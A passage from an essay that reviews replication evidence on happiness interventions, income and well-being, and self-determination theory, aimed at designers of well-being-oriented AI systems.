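Defenders of the original studies usually attribute failed replications to regression to the mean, poor methods in the new study or a change of context.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. SCORE replicated only positive results, so some decline was inevitable. But about nine in ten of the results in these papers were significant, so researchers and journals had done most of the selecting before SCORE began. Regression to the mean can explain the decline without any misconduct by the original researchers, but a designer still has reason to discount the published effect.

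It may also be too small to explain the whole decline. After correcting for selection, the blog analysis predicted that 68% of the 222 findings would be significant again in exact replications of the same size. Only 42% were, even though many of the replications were larger, which suggests that the effects were weaker in the new studies. But Vu and Faridani assume that the true effect stays the same, and their model's predictions matched the outcomes of 70 earlier replications well. The two analyses share some data but correct for selection differently, and it is not yet clear which is right about how much of the decline remains after that correction.

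The complaint that replications are badly done applies less to SCORE, which used original materials and advance review. But even a well-run replication can miss a small effect. A replication with 545 people will almost never miss a correlation of 0.25, but it will miss a correlation of 0.10 about a third of the time. One failure is therefore weak evidence that there is no effect. In Vu and Faridani's economics example, a failed replication of the same size raises the probability of a near-null effect only from 16% to 21%, while a successful one lowers it to 2%.

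Some evidence suggests that findings replicate less often when the context changes. The blog analysis included a separate comparison of 36 findings whose original evidence was very strong. Two language models rated how closely each replication matched the original in its participants, materials, design, period and procedure. Of the 24 close replications, 21 succeeded, compared with 6 of the 12 looser ones. One of the failures concerned plumbing firms that chose names beginning with "A" or a number to come first in the telephone directory; by the time of the replication in 2020, customers were using Google. The comparison is small and exploratory, and it leaves out the weaker findings, which fail more often.

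If this defence is right, it is a problem for AI designers. Replication teams try to keep the original conditions, but a designer who applies a finding about conversations between friends to a chatbot changes them far more than most of these teams did.

### Predicting which claims will replicate

Designers can't wait for a replication of every claim they want to use, so it would help to know which ones are likely to replicate.

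SCORE first asked people to predict whether published claims would replicate. In the Replication Markets project, participants traded contracts that paid out according to whether a claim replicated, and the price served as the forecast. In the repliCATS project, small groups discussed each claim and the organisers combined their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) checked forecasts from both projects against 37 replications. The markets classified 73% of the claims correctly and the groups 68%. The Center for Open Science gives higher figures, 76% and 78%, but these come from whichever scoring method worked best.

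Other tests of human forecasts are less encouraging. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that replication outcomes had a correlation of 0.43 with market prices and 0.26 with survey forecasts. They concluded that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting its result. Forecasters also tend to overestimate the replication rate, by about 10 percentage points on average according to *Replication Markets in the Social and Behavioural Sciences*.

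A calculation from p-values predicts whether a finding will replicate about as well as a market does. Vu and Faridani compared the two using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a successful replication and 0 for a failed one. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Across 70 replications, their calculation scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220. For the psychology findings, both scored 0.243, barely better than answering 50% every time.

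DARPA had hoped that machines could do this job cheaply. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that SCORE's three AI systems could not tell replicable claims from the rest. Newer systems do better. In 2025 the Center for Open Science opened a public competition with claims from SCORE. None of the 10 teams in the first round beat a Brier score of 0.25. With the first-round outcomes as training data, all 15 teams in the second round beat it, according to the center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*. The typical second-round team still classified only 63% of claims correctly, based on figures in *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds.

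The final round is the closest to a designer's situation, because it used 41 claims about health behaviour from a different replication project. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that only 8 of the 15 teams beat 0.25. Part of the reason is that only 46% of the claims replicated, fewer than in the earlier rounds, and the most confident forecasts were much too high.

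Combining people and machines may improve estimates of whether findings will replicate. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained trading programs on 402 past replications and let them trade alongside researchers on 30 SCORE claims. The mixed markets mostly matched or beat markets of programs alone, except in marketing and education.

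In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had language models answer as if they were participants in 14 studies, and checked whether the simulated answers supported the original findings. The best model reached an F1 score of 77%. F1 combines the share of studies marked replicable that did replicate with the share of replicable studies that the model identified. But 9 of the 14 studies had replicated, so if the researchers calculated F1 in this usual way, calling every study replicable would have scored 78%. The models they used, such as GPT-4o, are also well behind those of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

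For now, forecasts are most useful for deciding which claims to test first. Among the claims that the teams' best models ranked in the top fifth in the final round of the competition, 61% replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. A designer who used only the top fifth would have avoided many failures, but about four in ten of the claims they used would still have failed to replicate.

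## Which exercises for raising well-being survived large tests

Designers no longer have to rely on forecasts for claims about several popular happiness exercises, because researchers have retested them over the past decade on hundreds or thousands of people, often with preregistered plans. Some of the exercises improve people's mood, at least for a few minutes or days. There is much less evidence that any of them makes people more satisfied with their lives months later.

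### Two reviews with strict entry rules

A journalist once asked Elizabeth Dunn, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, how rigorous the research was behind common advice such as meditating or spending time in nature, and Dunn realised she didn't know. According to Science News' *Time in nature or exercise is touted for happiness* (2023), she and her colleague Dunigan Folk searched the web for phrases like "how to be happy" and noted the five strategies that media stories recommended most: practising gratitude, being social, meditating, exercising and spending time in nature.

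Folk and Dunn then looked for every experiment that had tested one of the five strategies on people outside clinical groups. They found 532, according to Nautilus' *Bummer* (2023). They kept those with enough participants to detect a realistic effect, a preregistered plan, or both. Only 57 papers qualified, according to LAist's *The Science Of Happiness Sounds Great. But Is The Research Solid?* Almost 95% of the experiments on meditation, exercise and nature had too few participants. The outcome studied was subjective well-being, which combines people's feelings with their satisfaction with life.

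Their next review, in the *Annual Review of Psychology*, covered any strategy for raising happiness but accepted only preregistered experiments. Scientific American's *Here’s the Happiness Research that Stands Up to Scrutiny* reports that 48 papers qualified, and NZ Herald's *The science of happiness* counts 65 studies. Folk and Dunn found support for gratitude, sociability and spending money on other people, and good evidence that giving cash to poor people makes them happier. They found no clear evidence that volunteering, random acts of kindness or meditation raises happiness, and no preregistered studies on exercise or nature. Dunn warned that the effects in preregistered studies tend to be small, and compared them to losing about four pounds on a diet.

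In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review of happiness-increasing strategies in mentally healthy people*, two researchers questioned the review's criteria for including studies. Geoffrey Bird, an Oxford neuroscientist, objected that preregistration doesn't make a bad study good, and that a study without it isn't necessarily bad. He added that researchers can combine small studies to estimate how well something works. Peter Malinowski, a health psychologist who studies meditation, made a similar point about meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and said that standards of rigour will keep changing.

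Bird is right that a careful experiment from 2005 may be sound, but without a preregistered plan, readers usually can't tell. Folk and Dunn's verdict on exercise is therefore about how much is known, and it gives no reason to think that running fails to make people happier. It is harder to say whether pooling small studies can make up for their weaknesses, because that depends on which ones get published.

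The reviews also left out research on patients. Simon Goldberg, a psychologist who studies meditation, told Scientific American that this rule and the preregistration rule excluded hundreds of relevant studies, and that meditation training clearly reduces symptoms of anxiety and depression. Some of a chatbot's users will have these conditions, so a designer can't rely on the reviews to show what would help every user.

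### Gratitude

*What is the Optimal Way to Give Thanks?* describes the two forms that gratitude exercises usually take. In one, people write down three to five things they are grateful for, such as their health. In the other, they write a letter to someone who has been especially kind to them and deliver it in person.

The largest experiment is Coles, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *A multinational megastudy of the effects of gratitude practices on subjective well-being*. A megastudy tests several interventions side by side in one large experiment. This one had 10,696 participants in 34 countries, which the researchers chose to cover a wide range of cultures. Jones (2026), in *Mega-study analyzes the impact of gratitude interventions*, lists the six gratitude practices:

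- writing a message to someone and sending it
- writing a letter to someone without sending it
- listing five things to be grateful for
- thinking of five good things from the previous day and imagining life without them
- writing a letter of thanks to God or another higher power
- Naikan reflection, which means writing about what one received and gave over the past week and how one could help more

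People in the comparison groups wrote about a past event, wrote about interesting recent events, or only answered the questionnaire.

Straight after the exercise, the gratitude groups reported more positive feelings than the comparison groups ($d = 0.37$). A random person from the gratitude groups would outscore a random person from the comparison groups about 60 times in 100. The gratitude groups also reported more optimism ($d = 0.24$), fewer negative feelings ($d = 0.22$) and less envy ($d = 0.16$). Their life satisfaction was only slightly higher ($d = 0.12$), which corresponds to outscoring the comparison groups about 53 times in 100. We would expect this pattern if a few minutes of writing can improve someone's mood but do little to change how they see their life as a whole.

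People in the gratitude groups also felt more indebted ($d = 0.15$). Coles and colleagues had predicted this and count it as an improvement, because people who feel they have received something may give something back. It is less clear whether chatbot users would welcome feeling indebted. Paulo Boggio, one of the Brazilian co-authors, told Jones that very grateful people can feel good and indebted at the same time.

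The effects varied more between countries than between exercises. Coles and colleagues measured this variation with $\tau$ (tau), the standard deviation of the true effect. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.19 across countries, depending on the outcome, but never exceeded 0.08 across exercises. The exercises worked well in Mexico and hardly at all in Norway. In a country picked at random, Coles and colleagues would expect an improvement in positive feelings but not in the other five outcomes.

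Writing and sending a message had the largest effect of the six practices, and listing five things had the smallest. Boggio thinks contact with another person explains the difference. If so, the exercise that is easiest to build into an app is also the least effective. But the practices differed so little that the choice between them matters less than where the users live.

Earlier studies broadly agree with the megastudy. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of gratitude interventions on well-being across cultures* (Choi, Cha and colleagues, 2025) pooled 145 papers with 24,804 participants from 28 countries. The average effect on well-being was $g = 0.19$ (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.22), where $g$ is a version of $d$ with a small correction for sample size. This average falls between the megastudy's results for life satisfaction and for positive feelings. Like the megastudy, the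 pooled studies showed larger effects on positive feelings than on other outcomes, and real differences between countries. However, four of the five people who wrote the meta-analysis also worked on the megastudy.

Neither result shows how long the benefit lasts. In one of the preregistered experiments that Scientific American describes, some of the more than 900 undergraduates expressed gratitude in letters, texts or social media posts, while the others listed their daily activities. The gratitude group felt happier and more satisfied with their lives the next day, but it isn't known how the groups would have compared a month later.

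### Spending money on others

In 2008 Dunn, Lara Aknin and Michael Norton published an experiment in which 46 people received money and instructions to spend it on themselves or on someone else. Those who spent it on someone else were happier. With 46 people in two equal groups, a difference has to reach about $d = 0.6$ to be statistically significant, so the published effect may well be exaggerated.

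*Prosocial spending encourages happiness* (2022) reports a close replication with 133 people. The original analysis showed no significant difference this time, but an additional analysis of a more direct measure of happiness did. The additional analysis deserves less weight than the main one, but the main result is also weak evidence, because a study of this size would miss a true effect of 0.2 about four times in five.

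*Does spending money on others promote happiness?* gives a better answer. *Does spending money on others promote happiness?* (2020) is a registered replication report on three much larger experiments:

| Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 712 students | Bought something for themselves or for a stranger in need | Those who bought for the stranger were happier at that moment |
| 1,950 adults | Recalled spending money on themselves or on someone else | No significant difference |
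| 5,199 people | The same recall task, with changes to make them engage with it more | Those who recalled spending on someone else were slightly happier |

The researchers suspected that people in the second experiment had not engaged with the task, so they revised it and tried again. If the recall task has an effect of 0.2, an experiment with 1,950 people would detect it about 99% of the time, so the result at that size is hard to explain as bad luck. With 5,199 people, even a difference of about 0.05 is statistically significant, so the positive result in the last experiment is compatible with a very small benefit. Buying something for a stranger seems to do more than remembering an old gift, and a chatbot that reminds users of their past generosity is closer to the remembering exercise.

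*The Emotional Rewards of Prosocial Spending Are Robust and Replicable* covers all 15 published preregistered experiments on the question. It describes the evidence as somewhat mixed but concludes that the benefit is real in large samples, particularly when people have some choice about giving and can see how their gift helps. Some of the people defending the finding also discovered it. Dunn co-wrote both of the strict reviews, and Aknin co-wrote a further review of generosity experiments. Preregistration limits how much their expectations could have influenced the new experiments, but it doesn't limit how they summarize mixed results.

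### Acts of kindness

The evidence that kindness in general raises well-being is weaker than the evidence for spending money on others. *A narrative review of the consistency, rigor and generalizability of experiments* (Proulx, Castaneto and colleagues, 2025) covers 71 experiments on all kinds of generous behaviour. Only 19 were preregistered, and about half of those had enough participants. Nearly four in five of the preregistered experiments tested spending, so other kinds of generosity have had very few good tests. Earlier meta-analyses found a small, consistent gain in happiness, but mostly from small studies of people in rich Western countries.

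In one preregistered experiment, participants performed acts of kindness for other people, did kind things for themselves, or listed what they had done that day. Scientific American reports that after four weeks, those who had been kind to others were no better off. This result weakens the case for rewarding a chatbot that recommends good deeds to adults, though it doesn't refute the experiment with preadolescents that Anderson and colleagues cite.

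### Talking to people

Folk and Dunn's 2023 review included two large preregistered experiments in which talking to strangers improved people's mood. A third large experiment had a similar result but was not preregistered. In one study, researchers randomly assigned commuters to talk to a stranger on the journey. Nautilus reports that the reviewers still thought there were too few studies for strong conclusions.

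In another preregistered experiment, 71 adults spent a week trying to be "bold, talkative, outgoing, active and assertive", while another 76 tried to be unassuming, sensitive, calm, modest and quiet. The outgoing group reported better moods during the week, though introverts benefited less. Since both groups were following instructions, part of the gap could have come from people feeling worse when they tried to be quiet. The instructions may also have made it fairly obvious what the researchers hoped to find.

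These experiments agree with the University of Kansas study, in which one conversation with a friend improved people's day whatever they talked about. Together, the results support designing a chatbot to encourage its users to talk to other people.

### Smiling

Research on smiling shows that a finding can survive large tests even when its best-known demonstration does not. In 1988, researchers asked 92 Illinois undergraduates to hold a pen in their mouths while looking at *The Far Side* cartoons. Some held it with their teeth, which forces the face into a kind of grin, and others held it with their lips, which produces a pout. The grinning students found the cartoons slightly funnier.

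In 2016, 17 laboratories reported that they had retested the pen effect with 1,894 people and had not found it. About two dozen laboratories in 19 countries then jointly ran a new experiment with nearly 4,000 people. Some participants held the pen in their teeth, and others copied a picture of someone smiling. The pen again had no effect, but according to Scientific American, the people who copied a smile reported better moods. A different team reported in 2023 that this happened even when participants did not expect it to, which makes it less likely that they were just giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

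A designer who had read only the 2016 result might have concluded that smiling does not affect mood. The 1988 paper alone might have led the designer to believe the general claim, which is right, because of a procedure that doesn't work. It therefore matters whether the designer intends to use the general claim or that specific procedure.

### Mindfulness, exercise and nature

Mindfulness exercises train people to pay attention to the present moment without judging it. They are much more popular than the strict evidence justifies. The 2023 review found one preregistered experiment, which showed no benefit, and eight experiments with enough participants. In six of the eight, courses in mindfulness-based stress reduction raised happiness. But these courses usually include group discussion, and Dunn told LAist that the benefit could come from being with other people instead of from the meditation.

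Larger trials of mindfulness have had mixed results, partly because they measured different things. Alessandro Sparacio and colleagues (2024) had 2,239 people at 37 sites do one of four short mindfulness exercises or listen to a story. All four exercises lowered stress immediately afterwards. The MYRIAD trial (2022) followed more than 8,000 British pupils aged 11 to 13. Some schools added a course of mindfulness lessons, and the others kept their usual social and emotional teaching. A year later, the pupils who had taken the course had no better well-being and no lower risk of depression. So these exercises quite plausibly give willing adults short-term relief, but that is a poor reason to expect lasting gains when an institution gives them to everyone.

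The 2023 review found 12 exercise experiments with enough participants, none of them preregistered. In five, people felt happier after a single session, but only compared with dull alternatives such as sitting in silence or watching a documentary about bookbinding. Science News quotes the reviewers on this point. A single session may not make people happier than a more enjoyable activity, such as reading a good book. Of six experiments on longer programmes, one found a lasting benefit and five, which ran for between two weeks and a year, found none.

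Only four of the nature experiments had enough participants. All four supported a benefit, but none had a preregistered plan. It is also difficult to keep participants from knowing that they are in a natural setting, and Nautilus notes that their expectations or the researchers' may have influenced the results.

### Why pooled trials show larger effects

*A systematic review and network meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials*, by Wilkie, Fisher and colleagues, pooled 183 trials with 22,811 adults and found much more favourable results. Nearly every type of exercise improved well-being compared with doing nothing. The average effect was 0.44 for mindfulness, 0.42 for physical exercise, 0.49 for yoga and 0.41 for single exercises from positive psychology, such as writing down three good things that happened. Nature programmes were the exception, at 0.05, but with only four small trials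 the confidence interval ran from -0.38 to 0.47.

A network meta-analysis compares treatments that researchers have rarely tested against each other. If yoga beats no treatment by 0.49 and exercise beats no treatment by 0.42, then yoga should beat exercise by about 0.07. The method combines this indirect estimate with any direct comparisons, which put yoga ahead by 0.17. The combined estimate is 0.08, but it is so uncertain that either treatment could be better. The method works only if the trials are similar enough to compare, and it can't remove a bias that affects most of them.

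White, Uttl and Holder had already found a bias of this kind when they reanalyzed the studies behind two influential meta-analyses (*Meta-analyses of positive psychology interventions*, 2019). The older one had reported an average effect on well-being of $r = 0.29$, or about $d = 0.6$, and the newer one $r = 0.17$ for subjective well-being. After adjusting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they found an average of about $r = 0.10$, or $d = 0.2$. The effect on depression was generally no longer significant.

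Part of the problem was that the older meta-analysis gave every study the same weight, whatever its size. In White and colleagues' recalculation, a mindfulness study with 13 people had a correlation of 0.69, and a gratitude study with 208 people had a correlation of 0.08. The plain average of the two is 0.39, but weighting them by number of participants gives 0.12.

Weighting does not solve the problem when unsuccessful trials stay unpublished. Suppose an exercise has a true effect of 0.2, and researchers run 1,000 trials with 50 people each. Because the samples are small, the results vary widely. About 100 trials will find a significant benefit, with an average effect of about 0.70, and the other 900 will average about 0.15. If journals publish all the significant results and a fifth of the others, the literature will contain 280 trials, and their average will be:

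$$\frac{100 \times 0.70 + 180 \times 0.15}{280} \approx 0.35$$

Another 1,000 trials under the same conditions would make this estimate more precise but no closer to 0.2. This is the weakness in Bird's suggestion that pooling can rescue small studies. A single preregistered experiment with several thousand people would come much closer, because its estimate would vary little by chance and the result would be hard to leave unpublished.

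The 183 trials show signs of the same bias. The less precise trials tended to report larger effects, and Wilkie and colleagues rated 60% of the trials as having a high risk of bias and only 7% a low risk. They argue that these problems did not distort their conclusions much, because most of the effects stayed about the same when they removed the high-risk trials, removed the smallest trials, or added seven unpublished ones.

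This check is reasonable but not strong. Wilkie and colleagues counted a trial as small if it had fewer than 45 participants. A trial with exactly 45 still needs an effect of about 0.6 to reach significance, and one with 125, the average in their review, needs about 0.35. Many of the remaining trials were therefore unlikely to reach significance unless they overestimated the effect. There were also only seven unpublished trials, compared with 183 published ones.

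Bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The megastudy tested exercises that take minutes, whereas many of the pooled trials tested courses lasting weeks, and courses of five to eight weeks worked better than those of two to four. The comparison groups also differed. People on a waiting list know they are missing out, which may make a treatment look better than it would if compared with another activity. At least one large trial, cited by Wilkie and colleagues, supports the higher figures. It tested acceptance and commitment therapy with 1,162 people, had a low risk of bias, and found an effect of 0.37.

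For a brief exercise that a chatbot might suggest, 0.2 is a safer guess at the effect on general well-being than 0.4, because it is close to both White and colleagues' corrected average and the pooled result for gratitude. A longer course with good evidence of its own may do better, but the benefit may not last. Many of the 183 trials measured well-being only at the end of the course, and Wilkie and colleagues had too little follow-up data to analyse later effects.

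### Where each exercise stands

Dunn and Folk are now leading an experiment, the Global Happiness Megastudy, that should settle some of these questions. According to Positive News' *What's the true secret to happiness?*, it will randomly assign 30,000 people around the world to 24 cheap exercises, including weight training, acts of kindness and chatting to an AI bot, and measure everyone's happiness in the same way. If the participants divide evenly between the exercises and one comparison group, each group will have 1,200 people. The study would then detect an effect of 0.12, the size of the gratitude result for life satisfaction, about five times in six. The project has not yet published any results.

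Until it does, the evidence supports the following verdicts. Each applies only to the outcome in its row.

| Exercise | Outcome | Main evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude exercises | Positive feelings straight afterwards | $d = 0.37$ with 10,696 people (Coles and colleagues) | Held |
| Copying a smile | Mood straight afterwards | Nearly 4,000 people in 19 countries (Scientific American) | Held |
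| Talking to strangers, acting extroverted | Mood during the day or week | A few preregistered experiments (Science News; Scientific American) | Held, in few tests |
| Gratitude exercises | Life satisfaction straight afterwards | $d = 0.12$ with 10,696 people (Coles and colleagues) | Held but small |
| Spending money on others | Happiness at that moment | Positive with 712 people, null with 1,950, slightly positive with 5,199 (*Does spending money on others promote happiness?*) | Held but small |
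| Acts of kindness | Well-being over several weeks | Small gains in pooled studies (Proulx and colleagues), none in a preregistered four-week test (Scientific American) | Mixed |
| Mindfulness for adults | Stress and well-being | Less stress after one session (Sparacio and colleagues), moderate gains in pooled trials (Wilkie and colleagues), no clear benefit in the few preregistered tests of happiness (Scientific American) | Mixed |
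| Mindfulness lessons for all pupils | Well-being a year later | No benefit with more than 8,000 pupils (MYRIAD) | Failed |
| Holding a pen in the teeth | Amusement or mood | No effect in two tests by many laboratories (Scientific American) | Failed |
| Physical exercise | Lasting happiness | No preregistered experiments, and five of six large enough tests of longer programmes found nothing (Nautilus) | Not yet properly tested |
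| Time in nature | Mood and well-being | Four large enough experiments, none preregistered (Science News) | Not yet properly tested |

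## Money, adaptation, psychological needs and the positivity ratio

Broad claims about what makes lives go well can shape an AI system's whole objective, whereas a mistake about gratitude letters would spoil only one feature of a chatbot. Later, larger studies have shown that two of psychologists' broad claims are too strong. One is that people soon get used to any improvement in their circumstances, which would leave little point in rewarding a system for improving them. The other is that money stops mattering at \$75,000 a year, which would mean the system could ignore the finances of anyone who earned more.

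### Do people get used to everything?

Hedonic adaptation is the tendency of well-being to drift back towards its earlier level after something good or bad happens. The best-known evidence is a 1978 study by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They interviewed 22 winners of the Illinois state lottery, 22 people who had not won, and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a happiness scale from 0 to 5, the winners averaged 4.0 and the non-winners 3.8, which was not a significant difference. The winners also took less pleasure than the non-winners in everyday activities such as eating breakfast.

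The study doesn't show that good and bad fortune have no lasting effect on happiness, though many people have since cited it as proof of this. The paralysed group averaged 3.0, well below the others. With only 22 people in each group, the study would have missed a true effect of $d = 0.2$ about nine times in ten. The researchers interviewed each person only once, so they could not see whether anyone's happiness had risen and then fallen back.

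A lottery can be a natural experiment, because chance decides which players win. Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life* describes a much larger study by the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini. In 2016 they surveyed 3,334 Swedes who had played between 5 and 22 years earlier. Just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor, or about \$230,000. These winners were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing, and the effect had not faded after ten years. They also rated themselves slightly happier, but not significantly so. Lindqvist thinks people answer questions about happiness based on how they feel at the moment, and questions about satisfaction based on what they think they can ask of life.

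The money improved the winners' satisfaction with their finances, but not with their health or relationships. Most winners still had a significant part of the money, and many had cut their working hours. A smaller study of 137 winners, which Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues summarise, showed the opposite of adaptation. The winners were under more mental stress in the year of the win, and their well-being was slightly better two years later.

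The best evidence on bad events comes from panel studies, which question the same people year after year. Richard Lucas and his colleagues used a German panel of more than 24,000 people in two papers from 2003 and 2004. Widowed people took about eight years, on average, to get close to their earlier life satisfaction. People who lost their jobs remained less satisfied than before, even after finding new ones.

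Lucas also co-wrote the 2006 article that Anderson and colleagues cite for the claim that people get used to improvements. But the article revises adaptation theory, arguing that adaptation is often incomplete and varies between people and between events.

Anderson and colleagues' main proposal, to ask users how they are doing weeks later, does not depend on the theory, because the follow-up would show whether a gain had lasted. Assuming the answer in advance would be a mistake. Suppose a developer writes a reward that assumes every gain in well-being halves each month. A one-point gain then adds up to two point-months, whether it came from a joke or from finding a job. If the job makes the user one point more satisfied for ten years, the true total is 120 point-months.

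### Income and happiness

In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans. They reported that people's day-to-day feelings improve with income up to about \$75,000 a year and no further, while their ratings of their lives as a whole keep rising with income. The \$75,000 figure was only the midpoint of a survey bracket of \$60,000 to \$90,000.

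Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, found that average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, as steeply above \$80,000 as below it. He used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt at that moment, typically three times a day for several weeks. They answered on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good".

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why their results disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) traced the conflict to the Gallup questions, which asked people to answer yes or no to whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment during a lot of the previous day. Someone mildly content and someone delighted would both say yes. At high incomes, the average score for positive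 feelings was 89% of the maximum, so it had little room to rise. The questions could identify unhappy people but did not measure how happy everyone else was. When they reanalysed the phone data, they found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, at about \$100,000. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rose faster above that income than below it.

Even this smaller plateau is doubtful. Killingsworth and colleagues took the \$100,000 threshold from the 2010 study and adjusted it for inflation, rather than estimating it from the phone data, then fitted a separate line on each side. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that this method lets happiness jump at the threshold, which makes no sense as an account of how money affects happiness. When he estimated the shape from the data, a curve did not fit clearly better than a straight line,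 even for the least happy people.

Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, kept the two lines but estimated the break point from the data. The best fit put the break near \$200,000, and above it happiness was flat for both happy and unhappy people. But only about 9% of the sample had household incomes of \$250,000 or more, and the data group them into three income brackets. A flat line through three points is weak evidence of a plateau, and Bennedsen calls for more research before drawing firm conclusions.

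Life satisfaction appears to keep rising with income and wealth. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, Killingsworth later compared his sample with earlier surveys of millionaires and of people on the *Forbes* list of the richest Americans. Average life satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7 among people with low incomes and close to 6 among the wealthiest. Nobody had asked the wealthy groups how they felt from moment to moment, so their answers can't settle the argument about feelings.

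Up to about \$200,000, then, the data on day-to-day happiness fit a logarithmic curve:

$$H = a + b \log_2(\text{income})$$

$H$ is happiness on a scale from 0 to 100, $a$ is a constant, and $b$ is the difference in happiness that goes with each doubling of income. In the phone data, median happiness was about five points higher at a household income of \$250,000 than at \$15,000. That is about four doublings, so $b$ is roughly 1.2. On this curve, moving from \$30,000 to \$60,000 goes with the same gain as moving from \$100,000 to \$200,000, but an extra \$1,000 goes with a gain about five times as large at \$30,000 as at \$150,000.

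This partly supports the claim that Ruan and colleagues use, that extra income adds less above a moderate level. Each extra dollar goes with a smaller gain in happiness than the one before, but this is true at every income. A designer who wants a term for income should therefore use a logarithm rather than a cap. With a cap at \$75,000, a system advising someone who earns \$90,000 would treat a \$20,000 raise as worthless. With a logarithm, the raise is worth about a third of a point, which the system can weigh against longer hours.

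A third of a point is a small difference, and income is only weakly related to how people feel. The correlation in the phone data was 0.09. In Kahneman and Deaton's survey, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache.

The curve also compares different people at one time, so it can't show what a raise would do for any of them. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, object that the analysis did not adjust for anything else, such as good health, that could increase both income and happiness. They also object to the idea of an "unhappy group" that money stops helping. The least happy 15% of people who earn \$200,000 are not the same people as the least happy 15% of those who earn \$50,000. If money solved some people's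 problems, they would leave the bottom 15% and others would take their place.

### Giving people money

Experiments avoid these problems by choosing at random who gets the money. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) pooled 114 studies of 72 programmes that gave people in low- and middle-income countries cash with no conditions. On average, the money improved psychological well-being as well as food security, consumption and savings.

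Recent American trials of guaranteed income have been disappointing. The best known gave 1,000 people on low incomes \$1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group \$50 a month. Karoub (2024), in *Studies look at health, employment impacts of guaranteed income programs*, reports that the money reduced stress and improved mental health for only one year, and did not improve physical health. *Escaping hedonic adaptation is hard*, by one of the trial's researchers, describes the same pattern across several measures of well-being, even though the payments added 40% to the average household's income. The researcher suggests adaptation as a possible cause but stresses that there could be many others, such as people worrying in the third year about the payments ending.

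Smaller payments did no better. The Argument's *Giving people money helped less than I thought it would* reports that \$500 a month for two years had no significant effect on psychological well-being in Compton, California. But the recipients' other income fell by an average of \$333 a month, partly because they worked less, so they gained only about \$167 a month. Family Perspective's *In Research Digest* (2026) summarises a trial that gave low-income mothers about \$15,000 over four years without improving their mental health. One explanation the researchers offer is that an 18% rise in income is too small to overcome the other difficulties of poverty.

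The logarithmic curve gives little reason to expect a much larger effect. A 40% rise in income is about half a doubling, which goes with about 0.6 points of happiness out of 100. Given how widely American incomes vary, that is roughly $d = 0.04$. The \$1,000 trial had about 2,000 people in its comparison group, and a trial of that size would detect such a small effect less than one time in five. Its second- and third-year results are therefore evidence against a large lasting benefit but compatible with the small one that the curve predicts.

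A German trial had a much better result. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health, and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that paid people €1,200 a month for three years. Recipients' mental health and well-being improved substantially, and the improvement was still there 18 months after the payments stopped. They also slept better, saved more and spent more time with friends. The trial paid only a little over a hundred people, so the true effect may be smaller than the estimate. Still, if people always adapted to money, the benefit should have faded during the three years of payments.

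It isn't clear why the German and American results differ. Until it is, designers of systems that help people budget or claim benefits can expect the extra money to help poor users more than comfortable ones, but they shouldn't assume it will make a lasting difference to how users feel. Extra income is a weak proxy for well-being in rich countries, so designers would need to measure well-being separately.

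### Autonomy, competence and relatedness

Laukkonen and colleagues would use autonomy, competence and relatedness, the three needs in self-determination theory, as a short-term signal. Autonomy in this theory means acting for reasons one agrees with, which is different from independence. A patient who follows her doctor's instructions to take medicine is acting autonomously if she agrees with the reasons, but not if she takes it only to avoid a scolding. Competence and relatedness are closer to their everyday meanings, though relatedness includes caring about other people as well as being cared for.

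Much of the evidence for the theory is correlational. People who say their lives meet these needs also tend to report higher well-being, but someone in a good mood may rate everything higher. The questionnaires also overlap. The PERMA Profiler, one of the scales that Anderson and colleagues recommend, counts relationships and accomplishment as parts of well-being, so people who feel connected and competent will score higher on it almost by definition.

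The largest experiment on the theory's advice about autonomy ran early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), Nicole Legate and her colleagues randomly assigned 25,718 people in 89 countries to read one of two short articles about social distancing, or neither. The autonomy-supportive article acknowledged how hard distancing was, explained why it helped, and gave readers some choice about how to do it. The controlling article used shame and words like "must". Participants then rated their reasons for distancing, how defiant they felt, and how much they intended to distance.

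The autonomy-supportive article slightly reduced defiance, and the controlling article did not increase it. On a scale from 1 to 7, defiance averaged 2.54 among people who read the supportive article, compared with 2.79 among those who read the controlling article and 2.79 among those who read nothing. Neither article changed how much distancing people intended to do in the next week or the next six months.

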